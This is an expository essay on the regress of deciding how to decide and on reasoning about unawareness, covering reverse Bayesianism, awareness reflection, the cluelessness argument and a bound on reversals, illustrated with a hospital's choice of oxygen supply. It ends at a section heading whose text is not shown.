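Thorstad treats the regress alongside a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A traveller wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She takes the first room that meets all four conditions. This is a sensible way to book a hotel, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and take a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. She seems to have acted irrationally even though she decided rationally. The economist Frank Knight accepted this result in 1921, writing that when deliberation is not worth the time and effort, the rational thing to do is to be irrational.

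One common response, which Thorstad calls the *way of indirection*, is to say that an action is rational if it results from a rational procedure. The traveller's booking then counts as rational because she used a rational method. This response would address the regress by finding the best option at the top of the whole hierarchy, as in Lipman's model, and counting everything that follows from it as rational too.

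Thorstad objects that the way of indirection cannot separate the rationality of an answer from the rationality of the policy that led to it. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They could avoid such mistakes by checking every quick answer, but that would be exhausting, so a sensible policy for monitoring one's own thinking lets some errors through. The policy can be rational even though the answer is not, but the way of indirection would have to count the wrong answer as rational too.

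The *way of weakening* lowers the standard, so that a choice is rational if it is good enough. Jon Elster responded to the regress this way, suggesting that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't escape the regress, because the agent must still set an aspiration level, choose an order of search and decide when to revise her aims, and people often deliberate about all of these. He agrees that an agent must at some level act without higher-level deliberation, but says a solution to the regress has to justify doing so. The lower standard is also too permissive, because a home-seller could rationally turn down a higher price that came with no delay or risk, as long as the lower price was satisfactory.

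Thorstad instead proposes the *way of level separation*. He judges actions, ways of deliberating and ways of managing deliberation directly, comparing each with the alternatives at its own level. He keeps the demanding standard that a rational choice is the best one available. On this view, Premise 1 is false because the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on how the agent came to make it. Thorstad adds that philosophers should pay at least as much attention to the quality of deliberation as to the actions it produces.

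Each of the hospital team's three decisions can be judged without first settling a higher-level one. If the second supply has the higher expected value on the present sheet, recommending it is better than recommending the reserve. If the chance of a decisive find is 3%, ending the search today is a mistake that costs £1,000 on average. If the hour's meeting has a 40% chance of settling the disagreement, the team is right to skip it. So the team could be right about the supply and the meeting but wrong to stop searching.

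Thorstad thinks people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to considerations any higher. This is less convincing for a hospital, which can schedule a meeting about its meetings and appoint a subcommittee to review it. But he also argues that the best choice at a high level may be to do nothing, since deliberating at that level would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. The harder problem for the chair is that Thorstad offers a standard for judging choices, not a method for making them. She now knows what would justify skipping the meeting, but still has to guess whether the chance is 40% or 60%.

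### Habits and house rules

An experienced chair probably wouldn't calculate any of this. She might let a discussion run until it went quiet and then close it, a habit she picked up over twenty years without choosing it. Premise 1 implies that every decision she makes this way is irrational, which is hard to believe.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a gradual shift in philosophy from judging single acts to judging general policies for acting. A policy can be good even if nobody deliberated about adopting it. If the chair's habit gives better results across her committees than any other rule she could follow, she has good reason to keep it.

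She can also acquire such a habit without starting the regress, because experience can adjust her behaviour without her having to plan how to plan. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) reviews research on reasoning about reasoning. In the simplest kind of learning it covers, an agent notices some features of a problem, picks a way of dealing with it and receives feedback. Over many problems, the agent learns which ways work in which circumstances. The chair might learn that disputes about wording deserve five minutes and disputes about money an hour.

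This works only if the feedback comes soon enough and concerns the right thing. Callaway and colleagues scored every prediction their program made, but a committee that stops looking for hazards too early may hear nothing about it for ten years, or ever. Its members do get immediate feedback from the meetings themselves, since short meetings are more pleasant than long ones, so they can easily learn to stop when they are bored.

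An organisation can do better by imposing a rule, since it sees more cases than any one chair. Engel and Weber (2007), in *The impact of institutions on the decision how to decide*, argue that institutions influence which mental tools people apply to a problem, from conscious deliberation to spontaneous emotional reactions. A hospital could require two rounds of discussion before any vote on equipment, so that nobody decides on a first impression. An organisation can also spread the cost of finding a good rule. If it pays £10,000 for a study of past searches and 200 committees use the result, each committee's share is £50, a fifth of the price of the chair's one-hour meeting. Someone still had to decide how long to spend on the study, probably by feel, but this matters only if premise 1 is true.

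A rule can also be good by luck. Suppose a committee always stops at five o'clock because the car park closes, and five happens to be the ideal time. Under a strict version of level separation, stopping then is rational because it is the best choice available. Others would say that the members also need some reason to believe it is the best choice. The second view is more useful to an agent who wants to know whether to trust her habit, because it implies that she should look for evidence that the habit has worked in similar cases and drop it if the evidence turns against it.

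By that test, the chair can rely on a habit of refusing meetings about meetings, because little is at stake each time and everyone can see within a day or two whether an hour of planning would have helped. Her habit of closing the hazard list when the room goes quiet has much less support, because twenty years without an oxygen failure are poor evidence that her lists were complete.

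## Reasoning about possibilities that cannot yet be described

When the hospital team puts a 3% chance on finding something decisive, it gives a probability to something it can't describe. Economists and philosophers have studied whether an agent can reason consistently about what she has not thought of, but the usual models of knowledge can't represent her situation.

### Why a set of states leaves no room for unawareness

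Standard models of knowledge begin with a set of states of the world, written Ω. Each state settles every question the model covers, such as whether the tank holds the right gas. An event is a set of states, so "the tank holds the wrong gas" is the set of all states in which it does. An agent knows an event if it holds in every state she can't rule out.

In such a model the agent always has a view about the gas, because she either considers the wrong gas possible or knows that the gas is right. Adding probabilities doesn't change this. If the team gives the wrong gas a probability of zero, it must give the right gas a probability of one, which is a confident opinion, whereas a team that has never thought about the gas has no opinion. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) therefore requires that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation.

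A modeller could try to keep the states and simply mark the ones in which the agent is unaware of something. In 1998 Lipman, whose work on the regress came up earlier, and his fellow economists Eddie Dekel and Aldo Rustichini proved that this fails. Write K(E) for the event that the agent knows E, U(E) for the event that she is unaware of E, ¬ for "not", ∅ for the event that never happens, and ⊆ for "is contained in", so that whenever the first event holds, the second does too. Their three conditions are:

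1. *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
2. *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E.
3. *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

All three sound reasonable. The second allows her to suspect that she is missing something, but not to know that the missing thing is E, because then she would have E in mind. The proof also uses the fact that, in standard models, the agent knows whatever holds in every state (K(Ω) = Ω).

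Suppose there is a state in which the team is unaware of E, the wrong gas. By the third condition, it is also unaware of U(E). Applying the first condition to U(E), the team doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But by the second condition the team never knows U(E), so "the team doesn't know U(E)" holds in every state, and the team must know it after all. In symbols,

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

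so the team can't be unaware of anything. A second version of the theorem drops the assumption that K(Ω) = Ω and assumes only that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it. The result is hardly better, since an agent who is unaware of anything then knows nothing at all. A team that hadn't thought of the wrong gas wouldn't know that its tank stands outdoors.

### Two ways around the theorem

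In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided the result by using several sets of states, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. The states in a poor set don't specify which gas is in the tank, and an agent can do all her reasoning with that set even if the modeller uses a richer one. "The gas is wrong or it isn't" is true wherever it can be expressed, but an agent who lacks the vocabulary doesn't know it. The last step of the proof fails because the team no longer knows every such truth.

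Holliday keeps a single set of possibilities but lets some of them leave questions open. In his example, Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson, notices a dog if it barks but gives no thought to barking if it doesn't. The dog barks in one possibility and doesn't in another, while a third, partial possibility leaves the matter open. If the dog stays quiet, Watson is aware only of the partial possibility, so he lacks the distinction between barking and silence.

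Holliday avoids the theorem's conclusion by weakening Plausibility. Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking" holds in every possibility. As an event, it is the same as "it is raining or it isn't", which Watson knows. He therefore knows that he doesn't know he is unaware of the barking, contrary to Plausibility. This is less odd than it seems, because Watson can know an event under one description without understanding another sentence that describes the same event. The drawback is that the model describes what he knows about events, so we can learn little from it about which sentences he could understand or write on a list.

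Holliday also rejects the definition of unawareness that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use, under which being unaware of E means not knowing E and not knowing that one doesn't know it. He imagines an investor who is sure that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the losses by fraud. The investor doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. By this definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may think about it constantly. It would be more natural to say that he is overconfident about the profits and perhaps unaware of that kind of fraud.

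### What a discovery does to the old probabilities

Once somebody thinks of the wrong gas, the team has to fit it in among the possibilities it already had. Steele and Stefánsson build an agent's set of possibilities from the simple propositions she has in mind, so the set grows when she becomes aware of new ones. Ordinary probability theory's rules for learning don't cover this growth, because they assume a fixed set of possibilities.

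In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true, a discovery should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P gives the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ those after it. Suppose the hospital team is looking into a drop in pressure last month, and gives a probability of 0.6 to a sticking regulator and 0.4 to a leaking pipe. An engineer suggests that the vaporiser may have iced up, and the team gives this 0.2. The old possibilities now have to share 0.8, so the regulator gets 0.48 and the leak 0.32, and the ratio is still three to two. If the team later rules out the ice, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the rule's name. The rule doesn't say whether 0.2 was the right figure for the ice.

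The rule appeals to people who think that learning something new should not disturb unrelated opinions, but a discovery can bear on the opinions you already hold. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone points out that your birthday is coming up and they may be planning a surprise party. If you had put the affair at 0.6 and friendship at 0.4, you might now reasonably put them at 0.3 and 0.7. A party would give two friends a reason to meet in secret, so the secrecy is now weaker evidence of an affair.

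Defenders of the rule can say that you first became aware of the party, which did not change the ratio, and then reassessed the evidence in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that only the new idea prompts the reassessment, so splitting the event in two is an artificial way to save the rule.

They also discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani that is harder to split. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and lion each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Since the coin is fair, heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each. But heads and lion were also equally likely, so the rule requires lion to stay at 0.5 too, which leaves nothing for Stonehenge. If you give Stonehenge 0.1, which seems sensible, lion has to fall to 0.4 and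 the rule is broken. A defender of the rule who splits this discovery in two would have to give Stonehenge a probability of zero in the first step, so the whole shift in probability from lion to Stonehenge would happen in the second.

The same example is also a counterexample to a weaker rule, under which the old probabilities stay the same if we assume that one of the old possibilities is true. Assuming that the coin lands heads or lion, the chance of a lion was 0.5 and is now 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44.

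Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this kind governs how probabilities should respond to a discovery. They keep a restricted version, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same if the weaker rule holds for that pair and the discovery doesn't favour either of them. They admit that this is true by definition and so gives no independent guidance. The hospital team can still use it to see what to check. Icing may have no bearing on whether the regulator or the pipe is the more likely cause, in which case 0.48 and 0.32 are fine. But if the team adds an entry late, it should ask whether the new idea explains something that had counted for or against one of the old possibilities before shrinking all the old estimates in proportion.

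### Giving the unknown a probability and a value

These rules apply after a discovery, but the chair has to decide whether to keep looking before she knows what the team will find. She may expect to find something, as people who have often been surprised usually do. The agents in Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, by contrast, always treat their present view of the world as complete, however often they have been surprised.

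Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct an earlier model that included only known outcomes. They add an outcome called x, which means "none of the above". They imagine a patient choosing between an established drug and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Each drug can succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined, which gives nine possible states. The earlier model would include only the four states without x. In the new model, a patient can reasonably prefer the established drug because she thinks the other is more likely to produce x.

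Economists usually infer an agent's probabilities and utilities from the bets she would accept, which is difficult when one outcome, x, is indescribable. A promise to deliver "whatever is discovered" makes sense only if a discovery occurs. If both drugs turn out to have only known effects, there is nothing to hand over. Karni and Vierø therefore allow only bets that someone could settle, and they show how an agent's preferences among these bets can reveal both how likely she thinks a discovery is and how much utility she attaches to x. They interpret a high utility as excitement about the unknown and a low one as fear.

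In their model, a discovery can also raise or lower the probability of further surprises. When explorers found a new region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised many others. Finding the wrong gas could change the hospital team's expectations in either direction. One member may say that one fewer hazard remains to be found, while another points out that the team had never considered what was in the pipes and may have missed a whole family of hazards.

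Steele and Stefánsson use a *subjective catch-all* to stand for the possibilities an agent suspects she has left out and may later be able to describe. They don't think the value of the unknown is mainly a matter of how she feels about surprises. The catch-all avoids their earlier objection to "something else" because she doesn't have to form an idea of every remaining way the world might be. People often reason with vague categories. For example, a commuter choosing between a bike and a car can allow for "some unusual incident on the road" without listing specific ones such as collisions or magpie attacks.

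In their main example, a policymaker is deciding whether to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. She may favor spraying in every case she can describe and still decide against it, because she expects the cases she can't describe to be bad enough to outweigh the others. She may base this expectation on evidence, such as the disruption caused by unforeseen effects of earlier technologies, as well as on fear.

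We can partly infer a team's view of the unknown from what it chooses. Suppose a hospital could buy a new kind of generator to make its own oxygen instead of buying a second tank, and that the generator is £40,000 better on average across the listed possibilities. If the team gives the catch-all, which covers everything unlisted, a probability of 10% and still prefers the tank, it must think that the unlisted possibilities favour the tank by more than £360,000 on average, since 0.9 × 40,000 = 0.1 × 360,000. If it gives the catch-all 20%, the figure is £160,000. The team can use this calculation to check whether it believes what its choice implies, but not whether that belief is correct. The choice alone also doesn't show whether the team expects a small chance of a terrible surprise or a larger chance of a milder one.

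### Agreeing with a more aware self

If an agent expects to become aware of more possibilities, her present probabilities should take this into account. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this, *awareness reflection*. If her awareness will grow by some later time and nothing else will change, her present probability for any proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, if she expects to be more worried about a risk once she is more aware, she should be more worried about it now.

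They also give an argument from betting. Suppose you put the chance of sun tomorrow at 0.4, but are sure you will lower it to 0.3 once you have thought of more kinds of weather. A bookmaker can sell you a £1 bet on sun for 40p today and buy it back for 30p later. You think each trade is fair when you make it, but you lose 10p whatever the weather. If the lower probability is only one of several you might end up with, the bookmaker needs up to four bets, but you still lose for certain.

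The principle requires the hospital team to allow now for what it might find later. Suppose its list implies a 2% chance that the supply will fail next year. The members think there is a 30% chance that another week of work would uncover something that raised the figure to 6%, and that otherwise it would stay at 2%. The team's estimate today should then be the weighted average, 3.2%. For 2% to be the right estimate today, a week without such a discovery would have to lower it to about 0.3%. Teams that treat each new hazard as an unlucky addition to an otherwise sound total are failing to allow for discoveries they had reason to expect.

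Becoming more aware can be worthwhile even though the expected change is zero. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you assign probabilities of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather. You expect that filling in the last category will move sun to either 0.6 or 0.2 with equal chances, which average to 0.4. If the beach is worth the trip only when the chance of sun is above 0.5, you would stay at home now but might go once you knew more. The example also shows how awareness reflection differs from reverse Bayesianism. Cloud will move in the opposite direction, to 0.2 or 0.6, so you are certain that the ratio between sun and cloud will change, yet you are consistent today.

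A similar principle applies to preferences. If the team predicts that it would prefer the second tank to the generator after further thought, it should prefer the tank now. Otherwise it might spend money to lock in the generator before it can learn more. Paying to restrict one's later choices can be reasonable for someone who expects to be worse informed later. Steele and Stefánsson mention a toddler's father who has a vasectomy because he knows he will forget the sleepless nights. The team expects to be better informed later, so it doesn't have this reason to restrict its choices.

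Awareness reflection doesn't apply if the agent expects something else to distort her judgment, such as a drug or an experience that changes her outlook completely. It also requires her to have some idea of what her later probabilities might be, so it doesn't help a team that has none. Like Douven's argument for further deliberation, the principle has no force against a team that is sure it has thought of everything.

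### Where the numbers for surprise could come from

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, include the prospect of surprise in the choice between actions. Their agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, each describing how some things in the world affect others. In one example, the Governor of a city in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, but they start breeding them for the money, many escape, and the city soon has more cobras than before. The authors score the outcome he expected at −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and the actual outcome at −5.

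The Governor gave no weight to being wrong. To represent an agent who does, Halpern and colleagues value an action a as

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the expected value of a on the agent's present beliefs)

where ξ(a) is her estimate of the chance that the action will lead to something she couldn't have foreseen, and v* is the value she places on such a discovery. The second part includes the value of her later choices. If, leaving those aside, the Governor had given the bounty a 25% chance of a surprise worth −5, its value would have been −2, no better than doing nothing.

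The Governor could get these figures only from hindsight, yet the model takes ξ and v* as given. ξ is easier to estimate than v*, because an agent can look at how often similar actions have surprised people. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she should expect more surprises when an action is unprecedented or a situation is more complex than those she usually handles. By this test, the oxygen generator should have a higher ξ than the second tank. The team may be able to estimate a number for ξ from a record of past discoveries, using methods covered in a later section. Without such a record, the team has to guess, and experiments described later have examined how well people judge an "all other" category.

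It is harder to say where v* could come from. On Karni and Vierø's approach, the agent's choices would reveal it, but they would show only what she already thinks. Steele and Stefánsson would look at how earlier surprises turned out, which is more informative but requires deciding which of them were similar to the current case. Using one number for every action is also a problem. A team that discovers the wrong gas in a meeting can prevent the harm, but if it makes the discovery on the ward, patients may already have died. A single v* would give the same value to both discoveries of this hazard.

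### When a bad list makes searching look pointless

Halpern and colleagues observe that novelty appeals to their agent only when her known prospects are poor. This follows from the formula, since v* is fixed while the expected value of the familiar actions can be high or low. They connect this pattern with psychological research on how people explore. The pattern often makes sense, since a diner whose usual restaurant is excellent has little reason to try the unknown one next door.

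In another of their examples, which is less reassuring, members of an imaginary tribe pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They expect a day that begins with prayer to be worth 9 and a day without it to be worth 0. Suppose they thought skipping the prayer had a 10% chance of teaching them something unforeseeable. Counting only a single day, they would skip it only if they valued that lesson at more than 90. Their mistaken belief makes praying look so much better than not praying that they never run the experiment that would correct the belief.

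An incomplete hazard list can have the same effect, because leaving out hazards makes a plan look better. Suppose two hospital teams can adopt a plan today or spend another day searching, at a cost of £2,000. Both think a day's search has a 10% chance of an unforeseen discovery, and both set v* at £100,000. The first team has a thorough list and expects its plan to be worth £70,000. In thousands of pounds, another day is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 68 = 71.2, so the team keeps searching. The second team has missed several serious hazards, so its plan seems worth £90,000. Another day is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 88 = 89.2, so the team stops. With these figures, any team that values its plan at more than £82,000 will stop, including teams that value it so highly only because their lists are poor.

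The second team probably has a better chance of finding something because it has missed so much. If it put that chance at 20% instead of 10%, it would value another day at £90,400 and continue. But the team cannot tell from its list that it should use the higher figure.

Part of the trouble comes from treating v* as a fixed amount. The earlier break-even calculations instead added a certain sum to the value of the present plan for a decisive find, so it didn't matter how good the plan looked. If both teams valued a discovery this way, they would both search or both stop. This would remove the bias towards stopping, but it wouldn't give the second team any reason to think its chance of a find is higher than the first team's.

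The comparison also assumes that adopting the plan today can't lead to any surprises. If the second team gives adoption a 10% chance of an unforeseen disaster worth −£100,000, the plan's value falls from £90,000 to £71,000. Another day of searching is then worth £72,100, even if a day without a find leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, so the team should continue. This calculation requires separate values for a hazard found while searching and a hazard found on the ward, which the model's single v* doesn't allow. The team also has to base the 10% on something other than its own list, such as how often other hospitals have had failures that weren't on their lists.

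## Using the record of a search to decide when to stop

Suppose the hospital team searches for another working week. It finds three new hazards on Monday, one on Tuesday, and none from Wednesday to Friday. One member says that three days without a new hazard show the list is nearly complete. Another replies that the team also thought its list was nearly complete the Friday before, and then found four more hazards in two days. Both are using the record of the search, which contains information that the list does not.

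How much a team can learn from its search record depends on how good it is at finding hazards. Suppose the members think it equally likely that many serious hazards remain or only a few. They expect a 60% chance of finding at least one in the next week if many remain, and a 20% chance if few do. A find should then raise their probability that many remain from 50% to 75%, even though one fewer hazard remains to be found. An empty week should lower it to 33%. But if a weaker team had only a 30% chance of a find when many remain, and still 20% when few do, an empty week should lower the probability only to about 47%.

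### Past discoveries as a reason for doubt

The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the record of science in this way in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and were later accepted. Darwin, for example, proposed that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's account, it seems never to have occurred to Darwin that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same hereditary material. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing alternatives too, and calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

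Critics reply that science now has far more people and better instruments, so the failures of Victorian naturalists may be poor evidence about science today. Any argument from a past record has this weakness. If a hospital committee missed a dozen hazards last year, that is evidence about this year's list only to the extent that the new team searches the same way.

A missing theory may make no difference to what anyone should do, but some missing ideas would overturn a conclusion about what to do instead of merely refining it. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these *crucial considerations*. For example, people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals such as chickens, which spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide, so a campaign against eating beef could increase the suffering it was meant to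 reduce. Someone who learns this has reason to worry that another discovery might reverse the conclusion again.

The worry grows as the consequences get further away. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They probably wouldn't have thought of making the scientific revolution happen sooner, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

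### The argument for suspending judgment

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws a sweeping conclusion from this kind of record. He writes for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. His argument is about impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone's welfare however far away they live in space or time. It has three premises:

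1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that this idealised self would value A more than B, less than B or the same.
3. Because of unawareness, people's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

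He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

Past reversals support the third premise because they suggest that more will follow. DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't expect the unknown good and bad consequences to cancel out exactly, even though nobody knows which outweigh the others, because each new discovery changes what we should expect of the rest. For example, a person who has just found a serious drawback has some reason to suspect others of the same kind.

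The strength of that reason is hard to judge, because she would need to know how likely she was to think of this drawback under each view of what remains undiscovered (DiGiovanni, 2025, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*). These likelihoods are the same sort of figures as the hospital team's 60% and 20%. The ideas that occur to people are also a biased sample. Someone who wants to act may think mostly of reasons to act, while a cautious person may think mostly of dangers, and both hear more from friends with similar interests than from anyone else.

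He therefore represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions rather than one, and counts an option as better only if it does better under every distribution in the set. In his illustration, research on controlling AI systems might change the chance of a permanent AI takeover by anywhere from minus two to plus one percentage points. He admits he made up the numbers, but says nobody has grounds for a narrower range. Since the range includes both helpful and harmful effects, the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the two aren't equally good either.

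The hospital may still be able to make a reasoned choice. DiGiovanni allows that people can compare options when they understand how the consequences come about and have succeeded with similar problems before. Engineers understand valves, and hospitals have run oxygen supplies for decades. DiGiovanni's argument also doesn't imply that an impartial altruist should keep searching, because further research also has unforeseeable consequences.

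### Disagreements about the record

An argument from past reversals needs actual examples, but participants in a forum discussion, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, doubted how many clear ones there were. DiGiovanni answered that in many of the disputed cases people had been vaguely aware that their plans might backfire, but gave the risk too little weight because they had not pictured how it would happen. He counts these cases as evidence for his argument.

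He has a point, because a vague entry can hide a possibility that would change the decision. A team may list "bad delivery" and give it a low priority because they imagine a late tanker. If they had imagined a tanker pumping in the wrong gas, they might have made a different recommendation. But counting every such case makes the record much longer, and a critic can fairly ask whether someone who knew a plan might backfire, and went ahead anyway, had overlooked anything.

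The forum ran a competition in August 2026 for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not award the extra prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding one (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends the common reaction of carrying on as before for practical reasons. The essay has to answer DiGiovanni's complaint that "ignoring" unawareness could mean two opposite things. One person might stop early and consider only nearby effects, while another might keep adding speculative considerations and act on a best guess about the total.

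Another reply applies to much smaller decisions. A chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as protecting her king, without any idea what a grandmaster would think of it. On this view, an altruist likewise shouldn't need to know what her idealised self would think. DiGiovanni answers that she doesn't need to know this, but she does need her reasons to favour the action on balance, and one reason in favour doesn't show that they do. People can still disagree about how much an undiscovered objection should count against a reason that someone has found.

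### Unawareness as unfinished calculation

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) is the entry that bears most directly on when to stop. It starts from the observation that some discoveries involve no new facts. For example, a campaigner against beef may already know what people eat instead and how long those animals spend in factory farms. When a friend points out what follows, the campaigner learns only what her evidence already implied. An ideal reasoner would have drawn the conclusion at once, but she had not yet thought it through.

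If unawareness is unfinished thinking, a person can ask how much her estimate is likely to change before she finishes. Let v be her current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let V* be the estimate she would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that her estimates form a *martingale*, meaning that she can't predict the direction of her future revisions. Upward and downward revisions then balance on average, so the expected value of V* is v.

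Let R be the expected total of the squares of all her future revisions. If the hospital team expects one more revision of £8,000 and another of £6,000, each equally likely to go up or down, then R is 64 million plus 36 million, or 100 million, in squared pounds. Its square root, £10,000, measures how far the final estimate is likely to be from the present one. Because the revisions have no predictable direction, R is also the variance of V*. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that further thought would reverse her preference:

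P(reversal) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²]

If the second supply looks £30,000 better than the reserve and √R is £10,000, the ratio is 3 and the chance of a reversal is at most 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, √R would have to fall to about £3,000, which gives a ratio of about 10. These limits are high because they allow for any pattern of revisions. If V* followed a bell curve, the chance at a ratio of 3 would be only about 0.1%. The chance reaches 10% when the final estimate has a 10% chance of dropping to zero and a 90% chance of rising to about £33,300.

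A related inequality, which West doesn't use, connects his bound to the cost of searching. For a given v and R, unlimited free reflection can improve the decision on average by at most ½(√(v² + R) − |v|). The table applies both bounds to an estimate of £30,000.

| √R | Ratio of estimate to √R | Highest chance of reversal | Most that further thought could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1 | 50% | £6,200 |
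| £15,000 | 2 | 20% | £1,800 |
| £10,000 | 3 | 10% | £800 |
| £3,000 | 10 | 1% | £75 |

A day of the team's time costs £2,000, so with √R at £15,000 the team should stop, even though there might be a 20% chance that more thought would change its decision. Changing the decision gains little if the two options turn out to be nearly equal. A team that kept searching until that chance fell to 1% would continue long after the search had stopped being worthwhile.

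West assumes the person clearly knows v, which DiGiovanni denies in the case of impartial altruism. If every number between −£20,000 and £30,000 is equally defensible, there is no single ratio to put into the formula. West thinks that once we treat unawareness as unfinished thinking, only ordinary uncertainty remains, and precise numbers are appropriate for that. DiGiovanni would say the problem is choosing those numbers. The hospital can avoid most of this dispute because it has prices, delivery logs and experience with similar equipment.

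### Where the bound can go wrong

**Revisions with a predictable direction.** West defends his first assumption with a betting argument like the one for awareness reflection: a person who expects to lower her estimate later should lower it now. This shows how she ought to reason, but a real committee may not reason that way. Suppose the team keeps finding problems with the second supply, cuts its estimate by £5,000 each week, and would do so for three more weeks. Its estimate should already be £15,000 instead of £30,000. With √R at £10,000, this correction raises the limit on the chance of a reversal from 10% to 31%.

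The team can check for this by reviewing its revisions. If nearly all of them went in the same direction, it has probably been starting from estimates that were too optimistic. A balanced record offers only limited reassurance, because a team that favours the second supply may have thought of all its advantages but hardly looked for its faults, which might come up only when someone less enthusiastic joins.

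**Large considerations first.** R covers future revisions, so the team has to project it from past ones. West suggests a *stick-breaking* model, in which each consideration takes a share of what is left, like a piece broken off a stick. In a simple version, each revision is half the size of the one before. If the team has revised its estimate by £40,000, £20,000 and £10,000, it expects further revisions of £5,000, £2,500 and so on. Then √R is about £5,800, and an estimate of £30,000 has at most a 4% chance of being reversed.

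One unexpectedly large revision can sharply raise the limit on the chance of a reversal. Suppose the next revision is a fall of £20,000 instead of a change of £5,000. The estimate is now £10,000, and if the team expects revisions to halve from there, √R doubles to about £11,500. The limit then rises from 4% to 57%. West's chart shows uncertainty rising after such a revision, and he regards this as a proper response to the evidence. The 4% limit therefore depended on the assumption that no such surprise was coming.

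West believes that people can usually predict which considerations will change their minds most, and therefore think of those first. Someone choosing between two research projects will ask early on how long each would take, and only much later which one her friend Bob finds cooler. Bob's opinion might turn out to be crucial if he becomes an influential politician, but West claims only that leaving it until last was right given her beliefs. Likewise, the hospital team could leave the shape of the delivery hose until last because it seems trivial, and be right given the team's beliefs.

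As evidence, he argues that it should be rare for people to think deeply about a question and only much later notice something decisive that they could have worked out from the start. In his experience, the most convincing reversals came from new facts. He admits it is hard to collect a persuasive set of cases. Stanford's history of science points the other way, because the alternatives that scientists missed were often compatible with evidence they already had, and some of the largest came last. But science is an unusually hard search, and a hospital team is more likely to think of its biggest problems in the first week.

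**The team's own estimate of R.** Cantelli's inequality proves only that a team that expects its future revisions to be small must also, to be consistent, expect few reversals. If the team thinks √R is £10,000 but it is really £30,000, the team will put the limit on the chance of a reversal at 10% when the chance could be as high as 50%. A complacent team will underestimate R for the same reason that it trusts its list.

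R may also be too large for the bound to be useful. If the team expects to keep changing its estimate by £10,000 a week forever, R is infinite and the limit is 100%. West accepts that someone who finds a wildly important new consideration every day cannot put a bound on how confused she may be.

Even a correct value of R would cover only what the team could learn by thinking about the facts it already has. Members who know that one hose fits two kinds of tank and that the same lorry carries two gases could work out the risk of a wrong delivery in the meeting room, but they couldn't do so if nobody had looked at the hose. The bound can therefore help the team decide when to end the meeting, but not whether to gather more facts, for example by talking to the driver.

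### What a chess engine shows

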